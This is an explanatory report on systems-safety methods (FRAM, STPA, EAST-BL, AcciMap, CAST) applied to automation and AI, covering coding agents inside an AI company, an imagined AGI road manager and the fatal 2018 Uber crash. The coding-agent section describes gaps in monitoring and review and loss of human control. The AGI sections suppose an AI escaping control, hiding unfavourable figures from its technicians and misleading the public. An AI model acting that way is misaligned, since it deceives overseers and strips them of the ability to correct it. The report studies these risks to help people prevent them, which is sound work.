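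Basic FRAM is qualitative and does not provide percentages like those in the table. An analyst would normally record only that the review was "on time" and "acceptable". FRAM can therefore be used where nobody has measured error rates, but the analyst cannot say whether the combined effect is a sixfold increase or a trivial one.

### Designing automation for observed work

A company can draw a FRAM model of its work before it adds an automated tool. The *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022) include two FRAM diagrams of code review, one without an automated style checker and one with it, so that the people involved can preview the change. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* recommends FRAM for a similar purpose in medicine. The guidance treats an AI tool's environment as the clinical team and equipment that the tool will join, as well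 as the patient population.

In *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, Stabenow, Jurosch and colleagues (2026) used observations of real dressing changes for surgical wounds at TUM University Hospital in Munich to decide what a future robot should do. A published guide divides the procedure into eight steps, from preparing the materials to disposing of the waste. In practice, the nurse or doctor treating the wound often has an assistant, who opens sterile packages and hands over their contents. The researchers wanted to know how a robot could take that role.

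The researchers recorded 28 dressing changes after gallbladder or hernia surgery. A scanner on the dressing trolley logged the materials used. An observer pressed a key whenever the assistant and the person treating the wound passed something between them, such as a request or an item, or when one had to wait for the other. The researchers then built a FRAM model from the observations, checked it against published descriptions, and interviewed a medical student, a senior physician and a hygiene expert about how actual practice differed from the official procedure.

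At first they also recorded how long each person spoke, but they dropped this because they learned little from it. The patient and the person treating the wound talked almost constantly about the wound, the family or the weather, while requests to the assistant were rare. Many handovers happened in silence, with the assistant standing nearby with the item ready and the other person reaching for it. Experienced assistants needed few requests because they knew which items to bring once they heard it was time to clean the wound.

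The model represents this work through functions such as "get material", "open material" and "hand over", with the scanned items as resources. Some functions have preconditions. For example, the assistant may be unable to choose a dressing until the wound is visible. Stabenow and colleagues derived several requirements from the model and the interviews:

- The robot should prepare several identical items at once when the wounds need them.
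- It should bring items that belong together without waiting for a request for each one.
- It should respond to movement and show without speaking that it is ready.
- It should pick out the few relevant remarks from a private conversation and keep that conversation secure.
- It should offer advice as a suggestion, because a patient who hears a robot correct a doctor may lose confidence in the doctor.

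The hygiene expert proposed that the robot go through the necessary items with staff before they approach the patient. An engineer who started from the eight written steps could easily have designed a robot that waited for spoken orders and asked questions when unsure, which would have interrupted the conversation with the patient.

The requirements are plausible but untested, since nobody built the robot. The 28 cases show how people work with a human assistant, and a robot would change that work. A nurse who trusts an experienced colleague to choose the right dressing may give a robot detailed orders instead. The study also used FRAM mainly to describe the workflow. It does not report an analysis of how acceptable variations could combine to harm a patient, so it is a better example of designing for work-as-done than of finding resonance.

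Grabbe and colleagues took the analysis further in their study of overtaking on a rural road. Supporters of automated driving often argue that human error causes about 90% of crashes and that removing the driver would therefore prevent about 90% of them. Grabbe and colleagues reject this inference because drivers also prevent crashes. Suppose that drivers cause 90 of every 100 crashes and prevent 900 others by compensating for bad weather or for other people's mistakes. An automated car that caused none of the 90 but prevented only 800 of the 900 would leave 110 crashes: the 10 with other causes and 100 that a driver would have avoided. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 90%.)

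The researchers built their model from documents and from observations and interviews in a driving simulator, and a focus group of peers reviewed it. They then used the simulator and structured interviews with drivers and automation experts to identify how each function varied, and estimated how that variation would spread. They concluded that designers should currently aim for adaptive automation, in which the driver and the car collaborate, rather than full automation. For the automated car, however, they relied on what experts expected of a potential system. The analysis is reasonable evidence about which tasks needed attention in 2021, but it cannot show whether automated cars now on the road crash less often than human drivers.

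### AI coding agents inside an AI company

In June 2026, Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham and colleagues applied FRAM to a workplace much like the invented software company. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is about AI coding agents that an AI developer uses on its own software. The researchers based a generic developer on the published safety frameworks and reports of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on laws and research, so their findings do not describe any particular company. They assumed that the developer already had substantial safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of code, restricted environments for at least some agents, and channels for reporting concerns.

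They examined the danger of loss of control, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. They used FRAM, STPA and STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a form of STPA for systems that exist mainly as a description.

An analyst using STECA lists who controls what and through which feedback, and records whatever the description leaves out. Carlucci and colleagues wrote such a description from the developers' public documents and from legislation. They identified 21 control relationships and about 50 gaps, inconsistencies and doubts about whether a control was adequate. Four control actions had no named executor:

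- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the AI may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of AI and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the quarterly summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders can reasonably expect to know who is responsible for them. The companies may well have assigned all four tasks internally, but nobody outside can check.

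The documents describe mechanisms that control access, restrict commands, test code and confine the agent, but they do not identify who writes and maintains the rules that these mechanisms enforce. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so if managers grant one small exception each week, a reviewer could find every change acceptable without noticing that the rules as a whole had become much looser.

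The documents also name an executive who can widen deployment by authorising temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues found no named counterpart with authority to narrow deployment. This gap is probably smaller than it sounds, because in their table the same executive can "authorise or restrict" deployment scope when deciding on scaling. The table clearly lacks a named person who can pause or restrict a model already in use.

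The STPA analysis used a simpler control structure, in which an oversight team, a software engineer and the AI agent control the company's code. It covered seven control actions and listed 22 ways they could be unsafe. In one, the oversight team shuts down an agent only after it has produced harmful output. The team might recognise the danger but lose time obtaining internal approval, or the warning might wait in a queue. In either case, every component could be working as designed. Where the public documents specify a delay, a person reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends, so the first action in an hour-long task would be reviewed about 90 minutes after the agent took it.

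Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept the STPA diagram simple, and none of its seven control actions is a reviewer's decision to approve code. This affects any comparison of the methods, because they might also have found the code review weaknesses they found with FRAM by using STPA if the diagram had included "approve the change." The dermatology example shows that analysts can use STPA to examine this kind of check.

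### Six functions and four patterns

The FRAM model has six functions. The first four in the table are foreground functions, whose variation the analysis examines. The other two are background functions, which the analysis initially treats as stable.

| Function | Who or what performs it | How the output varies |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software using the agent | Developer | Instructions range from detailed to terse, and approvals from careful to automatic |
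| Generate and run code changes | AI agent and the software that runs it | Code ranges from sound to subtly flawed, and its explanation from accurate to misleading |
| Integrate changes into the company's code | Automated checks, human reviewer and release software | Review ranges from careful to cursory |
| Monitor and oversee the agent | Monitoring software and human analysts | Risk scores vary in accuracy and may arrive late |
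| Provide infrastructure and computing power | Platform engineers | Treated as stable |
| Set policies, permissions and limits | Safety team, leadership, platform and security staff | Treated as stable, except in the analysis of drift |

The human reviewer should draw on four sources when deciding whether to accept or reject a change: the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the review policy and the monitor's risk score. But monitoring takes place after a session ends, so the score may arrive when the code is already in use. Carlucci and colleagues call the four sources independent. That seems overstated, because the policies also shape the developer's instructions, the agent's permissions and the monitor's thresholds, so a poor policy could weaken all four at once.

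That shared dependence underlies what they call correlated control drift. Over months, permission exceptions accumulate. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. Review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. Each decision makes sense locally, but all of them respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin of safety. Theories of organisational drift describe a similar process. The drift is worse here because human attention doesn't grow with the work. One of the Anthropic reports the researchers used describes people reviewing roughly thirty monitoring summaries a week. If the number of agent sessions doubled and people reviewed no more summaries, the share of sessions that led to human review would halve.

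In a model swap discontinuity, the company upgrades the agent overnight, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one. The skin clinic faced the same problem when the vendor retrained its AI. FRAM adds less here because the danger comes from one sudden change rather than several small variations, and because the researchers had already listed a mismatch between safeguards and capabilities as a hazard in their STPA.

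Codebase saturation develops slowly through a loop in which the agent writes code, the company integrates it, and the agent reads it as context for its next task. Reviewers and automated checks also use existing code and tests as a guide to what is normal. Suppose an agent tends to leave out a limit on failed login attempts. After a year, much of the company's code might lack that limit, along with the tests that should detect its absence. A reviewer who compared a new change with similar files would see nothing unusual.

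Rationale-anchored review can occur when a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code. The reviewer may then check whether the code does what the agent intended, rather than whether the company should want it done. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this can happen to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. Restoring the review time from five minutes to ten for each change would therefore not be enough. The company could instead ask reviewers to record a judgment of the code before they read the explanation, as the skin clinic could do with its AI's diagnoses. The experiments on automation bias make the pattern credible, but they do not show how strong it is among software engineers.

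The researchers discarded two other candidate resonance patterns. In one, confidential information left the company as a side effect of ordinary work, which they judged unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other, the gradual decay of the control infrastructure, turned out to be ordinary software quality management. Reporting the discarded candidates was useful because readers might otherwise suspect that an analyst could turn any worry into a resonance pattern.

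The analyses partly support one another. STECA showed that the public documents name nobody to maintain several policies, and the drift pattern describes what could follow if nobody maintains them. Carlucci and colleagues recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, although they ran all three in parallel and have not tested that order.

### Limits of the coding-agent study

FRAM is meant to model work-as-done, and normally requires observation. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so they modelled work-as-imagined. They could establish that a reviewer might receive the risk score too late, but not how often this happens or what reviewers do about it. They also used a language model to suggest couplings and candidate patterns and, for STPA, to draft about 250 loss scenarios. They presented the results as candidates for investigation and did not rank them by likelihood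 or severity.

An AI agent fits FRAM poorly because analysts using the method usually assume that technology varies little and that people account for most of the variation. An agent can produce sound code for one request and flawed code for a similar one, so its output varies as a person's does, but it works much faster. Carlucci and colleagues set the usual assumption aside and suggest formally extending FRAM to cover such functions. Until someone does, analysts must decide for themselves how widely an agent's output could vary.

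FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. None of the four patterns requires an agent to work against the company's controls. Doing so would go beyond ordinary variation, and an analyst could not rely on FRAM to anticipate it. An organisation concerned about that possibility also needs another form of analysis.

A developer could examine the four patterns with its own records. Grabbe (2023) argues that analysts can calibrate a FRAM model but not fully validate it, partly because interactions between functions are hard to prove empirically. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring the number of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, the time between an alert and an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They want developers to publish summaries and give the full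 figures to an auditor in confidence, because some details could expose security weaknesses.

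## Breaking links in networks to forecast risks

In the coding-agent study, the monitor's risk score could reach the human reviewer after the code was in use. An analyst might also ask what would happen if the score never arrived. With EAST-BL, the "broken links" method, an analyst asks this about every piece of information that people and machines in a system pass to each other.

Stanton and Harvey proposed EAST-BL in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* as an alternative to risk assessments that start from lists of human errors. A broken link means only that information failed to arrive, whether a person forgot to send it or a cable came loose. EAST-BL extends EAST, which researchers have used to describe naval warfare, air traffic control, railway maintenance and the emergency services, according to *Defining the methodological challenges and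 opportunities for an effective science*.

### Three networks and 24 failures

An analyst using EAST draws three networks. The task network links tasks that people do together or in sequence, or that affect one another. The social network links the people, machines and organisations that communicate. The information network shows which items of information they use and how those items relate. The analyst then labels each link in the task and social networks with the items of information that must pass along it. To break a link, the analyst supposes that one of its items does not arrive and records what could follow.

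Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to recommend which ambulance to send to each call. The social network contains the AI, a dispatcher and an ambulance crew. Each exchanges information with the other two, which makes six one-way links. If each link carries four items, the analyst has 6 × 4 = 24 failures to consider. The table shows four of them.

| From | To | Information that does not arrive | What could follow |
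|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | AI | The ambulance has broken down | The AI recommends an ambulance that cannot move |
| AI | Dispatcher | The location data is ten minutes old | The dispatcher sends an ambulance that is no longer the nearest |
| Dispatcher | AI | The dispatcher sent a different ambulance | The AI recommends the same ambulance for the next call |
| Dispatcher | Crew | The caller smelled gas | The crew enters the house without protection |

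Testing the AI on complete records of past calls would reveal none of these failures. But because the analyst breaks one item at a time, EAST-BL can miss dangers that arise only when two things go wrong together. The 24 items form 276 pairs, and FRAM is better suited to such combinations. The analyst also treats every item as either delivered or missing, so a message that arrives but is wrong counts as delivered.

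### Breaking nodes in a work domain analysis

A companion method starts from a work domain analysis, which describes what a system is for and what it has to work with. The analyst draws a hierarchy with five levels, from top to bottom: the system's purposes, the values by which people judge success, the functions the system performs, what its equipment can do, and the equipment itself. Links show which items support those above. In the ambulance service, vehicles make transport possible, and transport helps to save lives. The values might include short waits and fair coverage of rural areas.

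The analyst then breaks a node instead of a link, by supposing that one item in the hierarchy fails or that the system neglects it, and follows the effects through the hierarchy. For example, the AI might keep every ambulance in the city because this shortens the average wait. This breaks the node "fair coverage", and a rural patient waits an hour. An analyst who only broke links could miss this danger, because every message arrived.

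### An imagined manager of the roads

Both methods need only a description of a system, so analysts can use them before anyone builds it. In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) imagined MILTON, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. An AGI is an AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. MILTON controls driverless cars, road signs and surveillance systems, but ordinary drivers still use the roads. A team of technicians and programmers monitors it. Its goals are safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance.

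The eight researchers built this world themselves. They described MILTON in three online workshops, using a work domain analysis. Six of them then met for two days to draw the networks from that description, a STAMP control structure of today's Australian roads, published research and their own experience. The other two reviewed the result, and the team revised it until they agreed. One researcher broke the links, a second checked the work, and the rest reviewed it.

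They found 363 risks, 141 in the task network and 222 in the social network. Of these, 183 threatened safety, 132 efficiency, 73 public relations, 21 the environment and 18 the economic performance of the roads. One risk could count in several categories. Most were mundane. For instance, if MILTON's crash data doesn't reach vehicle manufacturers, they can't use it to design safer cars. Another 21 risks concerned MILTON escaping human control. In one, its plans do not reach the technicians, so they cannot tell what it is about to do.

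McLean and colleagues sorted the risks into these categories without estimating how likely or severe each one was. A missing traffic report that causes a jam therefore counts the same as a loss of human control. They also coded whether each risk would hold back improvements, counted 176 that would, and call this effect on MILTON's learning a core finding. The result is hardly surprising, because an analyst who removes information from a learning system will usually conclude that it learns less. McLean and colleagues concede that the point may seem obvious but argue that it shows which data such a system would need.

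McLean and colleagues report 546 links in the social network but broke only those that involved MILTON. Their connection scores imply that MILTON had about 31 links, or 6% of the total. The analysis therefore excludes failures in the other links, such as a traffic officer failing to tell the police about a blocked road. The researchers acknowledge this omission and describe their list as a subset of the possible risks.

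Some of their more alarming warnings involve links that still work. In the imagined system, MILTON probably has no direct contact with cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, but personal apps and social media are among the agents that can reach others in the fewest steps. McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON could use these channels to mislead road users or to campaign against human drivers. The harm would then come from the content of the messages. The network shows that MILTON could use this route, but the idea that it would want to comes from the researchers' assumptions about AGI.

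McLean and colleagues propose controls that include complete and varied training data, a design that copes with missing information, human oversight, and rules for conflicts between goals, such as a minimum priority for each goal. They also want the technicians to have access to MILTON's data, simulations and plans. But they think MILTON could hide figures that made it look bad, such as a rise in deaths. That would make the technicians' access less useful, and the state would need a source of crash figures that MILTON did not control, such as hospital records.

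### An imagined combat aircraft

The same eight researchers (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) also studied a future uncrewed combat aircraft run by AGI. In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, they broke the nodes of a work domain analysis. They concluded that the most critical risks came from an AGI that pursued its goals at the expense of other values, or that became too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from poor performance.

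Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, broke both nodes and links and grouped the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement (people losing abilities because they depend on the machine). They think existing processes for designing defence equipment can deal with most of the performance risks. The other categories need new controls on AGI developers, inside the AGI and in the wider system. *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence*, a project page from the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, lists regulation, codes of practice and monitoring among the controls on the wider system. The three-year project aims to design and test all three types of control.

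Salmon and colleagues say that conventional safety management has never had to deal with goal alignment or super-intelligence risks. This is convincing for super-intelligence, but less so for goal alignment. A benefits office that tries only to recover money also pursues one goal at the expense of other values, and analysts can study it with existing methods. An AGI might pursue such a goal faster and resist correction, which would make the problem harder but not new.

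The road study doesn't independently confirm these findings, since its researchers were the same people and shared the same expectations about AGI.

### Analysing a recommendation early in design

A method published in December 2025 deals with systems closer to those in use now, and with information that arrives in poor condition. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, want designers to examine how people and AI will work together before they build the system. ("Left shifting" means moving such work earlier in a project.) Their method has five steps:

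1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side.
2. Mark each point where one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each point.
4. Rewrite those failures to suit the particular system.
5. Trace the causes and effects of each failure through the diagram.

In their diagram, the person and the machine each repeat a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. When the machine decides on a recommendation, the person observes it, then orients, decides and acts.

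Larwood and colleagues apply the method to a hypothetical air traffic control system. A pilot asks to make an unplanned landing, the AI recommends a place in the landing sequence, and the controller either accepts it or uses another plan. The example draws on a real incident in December 2023, when a pilot declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy workload then missed a chance to land the aircraft sooner.

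To find failures, the analyst asks six questions about the machine's output. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | One sequence in 200 puts two aircraft too close together |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | The AI usually makes small aircraft wait too long |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Two identical requests produce different sequences |
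| Stability | Does a small change in the input greatly change the output? | An aircraft slows slightly and the whole order changes |
| Uncertainty | Does the system take account of doubtful inputs and report its own confidence? | The AI treats a pilot's rough fuel estimate as exact |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the design? | The sequences become useless as soon as one runway closes |

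The analyst also asks whether the person uses the output as the designer intended. For example, Larwood and colleagues consider a controller who cannot understand a recommendation in time. After several such recommendations, the controller may ignore the AI altogether (disuse) or accept its advice without understanding it (misuse). Working back through the diagram, they find that the cause may be unusual data near the limits of the design or a sequence that keeps changing. An analyst using EAST-BL would have recorded only that the recommendation was delivered.

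Larwood and colleagues suggest remedies such as a warning when conditions approach the design's limits, training in when to trust the AI, and monitoring for unusual patterns in how often controllers accept its advice. A high acceptance rate alone would be hard to interpret, since it could reflect either misplaced trust or good advice. The example illustrates the method but doesn't test it. They provide no fixed procedure for tracing effects and intend the method to supplement established safety and human factors analysis.

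### What the forecasts are worth

The total of 363 risks depends heavily on how finely the researchers divided the networks. McLean and colleagues limited the task network to five broad tasks to keep it manageable, and 15 of the 20 possible links between them existed. Those 15 links produced 141 risks, an average of 9.4 each. If the researchers had drawn the 37 sub-tasks within those tasks separately, with the same share of possible links and the same average number of risks per link, the network would have had 999 links and about 9,400 risks. The actual number of risks would probably have been lower, because a narrow sub-task needs less information. Still, the total could have been many times larger without the imagined roads being any more dangerous.

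Nobody can yet compare the forecast with events, because MILTON has never operated. By contrast, the hospital team that used STPA on its new radiation equipment could revise its analysis during the first year of treatments. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. They say no experts were available because, to their knowledge, nobody was developing such a system. Researchers have tested whether different analysts using EAST-BL reach the same results, but even perfect agreement would not show that a forecast was right.

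Parts of the road forecast are easier to check than others. McLean and colleagues point out that police today often write crash reports for legal purposes rather than to prevent crashes. A road authority could already check which facts these reports leave out and whether vehicle manufacturers need them. By contrast, one entry in the analysis is that MILTON may become dishonest with the technicians if its reasons do not reach them, but nothing in the network explains why this would happen.

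The researchers argue for forecasting anyway mainly because waiting has worked badly before. They say road transport has responded slowly to the risks of new technologies such as mobile phones and autonomous vehicles. They also expect governments to adopt AGI quickly if it promises to reduce road deaths worldwide, which they put at 1.35 million a year. Earlier research on AGI rarely specified what the system would do or where it would work, so it gave designers little to act on. When the researchers listed MILTON's tasks, they noticed that it would have to keep the public informed about its performance, and that people might reject it if it did this badly. They say earlier research on AGI risk had not identified this danger.

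These are good reasons to make the list, even though they don't make its predictions more reliable. A government planning a much simpler traffic system could already use the entries as design questions. For each piece of information, it could ask who needs it, how it reaches them, and how anyone would notice if it stopped arriving.

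## Investigating one fatal crash with AcciMap and CAST

Unlike the forecast about MILTON, an analysis of a real accident can draw on records. On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Green calls this the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving vehicle in *Death By Uber 1*.

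The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data, its camera footage and the operator's phone records. The report is detailed enough for an analyst to apply AcciMap and CAST to the same facts and compare the results with the official finding.

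### What the car detected

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own software, which drove the car along routes ATG had already mapped. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was on its second lap of an 11-mile route, travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

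| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
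| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere, so the car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors therefore detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never recognised that she was walking across the road. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object, as it did repeatedly with Herzberg. The software was also not designed to anticipate pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although ATG trained its operators to watch for them.

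The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. ATG defined an emergency as a situation that needed harder braking than the software normally allowed. The software then withheld braking for one second. ATG had designed this delay to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, and it expected the operator to deal with any real danger. No alert sounded when the delay began. When it ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. In that situation, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

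The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off. It shut down whenever ATG's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British research centre, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

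### The operator, the company and the state

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no activity.

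The NTSB found that an attentive operator could have avoided the crash, with 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* reported an early suggestion by Tempe's police chief, based on the video, that neither a human nor an automated driver could have avoided it. But the video made the road look darker than it was. In a test at the site four nights later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes, standing with a bicycle, when the car was 637 feet from the crash site.

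ATG banned phone use in its test cars and had a camera pointed at each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, ATG caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Its rules called for dismissal, but it dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

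Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. ATG then made recording easier by introducing a tablet and assigned both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, which allowed it to run more cars. ATG had no safety department. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also acted as safety manager.

Arizona required little of companies like Uber. According to Stanford CIS (2018), Uber refused in 2016 to comply with California's law on automated vehicles, and California revoked its cars' registrations. Arizona's governor responded on Twitter, "This is what OVER-regulation looks like!" Under an order he signed 17 days before the crash, a company testing cars with nobody inside had to state in writing that the cars met certain basic requirements, but a company with an operator in each car did not have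 to submit anything. At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited developers to report on their own safety measures, but it neither required these reports nor published evaluations of them.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed these contributing factors:

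- ATG's inadequate procedures for assessing risk
- ATG's ineffective oversight of operators
- ATG's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, in which people who supervise a reliable machine stop paying enough attention
- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing

It attributed the three failings at ATG to an inadequate safety culture.

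### Rasmussen's levels and tenets

Rasmussen saw safety as a problem of control shared among levels, so an analyst who follows him treats all of these as parts of one system. His framework has six levels: government, regulators and associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the work itself. It also includes seven claims about how accidents happen, often called his tenets. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, sets out the tenets for road crashes. The table gives an example of each from the Tempe crash.

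| Tenet | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|
| An accident has several contributory factors | The phone, the software's errors and the disabled Volvo braking all played a part |
| People throughout the system contribute, not only road users | ATG's engineers decided when the car could brake hard |
| The factors interact | The software withheld braking to give the operator time to act, but she was looking down |
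| Decisions at different levels do not fit together | ATG's phone policy had little effect inside the car |
| Communication and feedback between levels are poor or missing | Cameras recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched |
| Practice gradually migrates from safe to unsafe under pressure | ATG went from two people in each car to one so that it could run more cars |
| Events that would do little harm alone combine | The operator looked down just as Herzberg was crossing |

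### Building the AcciMap

An AcciMap is a diagram of the factors that contributed to an accident, arranged by level and joined by arrows. Stanton and colleagues began theirs with an Actor Map, which shows who shares responsibility for safety at each level. They used eight levels, adding national committees and international influences above Rasmussen's six, and identified 19 actors. For each actor, they asked what it had done or failed to do that influenced the crash. This produced an AcciMap of 39 decisions, actions and events. Finally, they drew up 21 possible recommendations covering all eight levels.

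The smaller AcciMap below uses the facts in the NTSB's final report. The last column takes the place of the arrows.

| Level | Actor | Decision, action or condition | What it contributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| National and international bodies | SAE International, an engineering association | Published voluntary guidance on road testing in 2015 | ATG could decide for itself how to supervise operators |
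| Government | Arizona's governor | Let companies test without applying if an operator was in the car | No state official reviewed ATG's plans |
| Regulators | NHTSA | Made safety reports voluntary | Arizona had no federal assessment to rely on |
| Company and city | ATG's leaders | Created no safety department | Nobody had the sole job of assessing the risks of testing |
| Company and city | City of Tempe | Laid decorative brickwork that looked like a path on the central reservation | Herzberg may have taken it for a crossing |
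| Management | ATG's operations managers | Removed the second person from the car | Nobody in the car could see the operator using her phone |
| Management | ATG's engineers | Withheld hard braking and switched off the Volvo's | Only the operator could brake hard in time |
| Driving | Operator | Watched her phone | She saw Herzberg too late |
| Driving | Herzberg | Crossed outside a crosswalk | She was in the path of a car that did not anticipate her |
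| Equipment and surroundings | Driving software | Discarded an object's earlier positions | It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact |

An analyst can trace one causal line from the governor's office to the driver's seat. Arizona required no application, so no official asked ATG how it would keep a lone operator attentive. ATG removed the second person without thoroughly checking the risks, and the remaining operator then watched television unobserved. A second line runs from the engineers' worry about false alarms to a car that depended on the operator for hard braking. The lines meet at the operator, who was the main safeguard against software failures and was poorly supervised.

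Some arrows have stronger evidence than others. The phone's effect is clear from the camera and the timing. The effect of Arizona's policy is much less certain, because an operator can also watch a phone in a state that issues permits. The NTSB pointed out that no comprehensive study had tested whether state rules on automated vehicles improve safety. An AcciMap has no standard way to show differences in evidence, so a reader may give a speculative arrow as much weight as a proven one.

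The recommendations also depend on accurate facts, however neat the diagram. Stanton and colleagues wrote before the final report appeared, using a short preliminary report and news coverage. They described the road as unlit and recommended better lighting, but the NTSB found that five of the six nearby street lights were working and lit the road well enough. They also said Uber had no technical guidance on testing because no standards existed. The 2015 SAE document gave guidance, including some on training and supervising operators, although it set no performance criteria. This changes the recommendation, because if guidance is missing, somebody should write it, but if companies are free to ignore it, a regulator may need to make parts of it compulsory.

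### Working through CAST

CAST starts with the loss and the control structure. The loss was Herzberg's death, and the hazard was a car moving towards a person in its path without braking in time. The analyst lists the controllers that should have prevented this and asks what each was responsible for, what understanding or model of the situation it acted on, and why its action made sense at the time.

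| Controller | Responsibility | Process model | Why the action made sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Avoid objects on the road | Herzberg was not in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact | Each new label removed the evidence of her movement |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | The car would probably manage while she looked away | She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode |
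| ATG's engineers | Make the software safe to test on public roads | The operator would react to a real emergency | The unfinished software was expected to raise false alarms |
| ATG's supervisors | Ensure that operators followed the rules | This operator was doing her job well | Nobody had reported her |
| ATG's operations managers | Decide how many people each car needed | One person could do both jobs | The tablet had made recording easier |
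| State of Arizona | Protect the public during tests | A person in the car made an application unnecessary | That person could take control, as in an ordinary car |

The entries for the software come from its data. The entries for the operator, the supervisors and the state are partly guesses, because the NTSB established what they did more fully than what they believed. An investigator using CAST would want to interview all of them about those beliefs. Explaining why the operator thought she could look away doesn't make it acceptable. She was breaking a rule she had been taught, but an investigator who stops there won't learn why she broke it.

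An event earlier in the trip suggests an explanation. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because the software was about to stop driving, and the operator took control three seconds later. She could easily have learned from this that the car would alert her when she had to take over. But in the emergency it gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have left her less than half the three seconds she had taken earlier. The software would have had to recognise the danger sooner, or someone would have had to make sure that she was already watching.

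CAST also shows that the controllers relied on one another, and each arrangement looks reasonable if the others work. The engineers counted on the operator to handle what the software could not, while the operator seems to have counted on the software. The supervisors waited for colleagues to report her, but after autumn 2017 no colleague sat beside her. Arizona required less of ATG because the car had an operator.

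Stanton and colleagues included a short CAST analysis among their case studies and concluded that the failures mainly concerned control rather than feedback. The final report suggests the opposite. Supervisors had recordings they did not watch, the operator got no useful warning, and the state had no routine way to learn how ATG ran its tests. With that feedback, any of them might have acted differently. CAST is good at finding such gaps, but it takes time and considerable knowledge. Stanton and colleagues add that complex human and organisational factors can be hard to fit into a hierarchy of control.

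### The official finding and the two analyses

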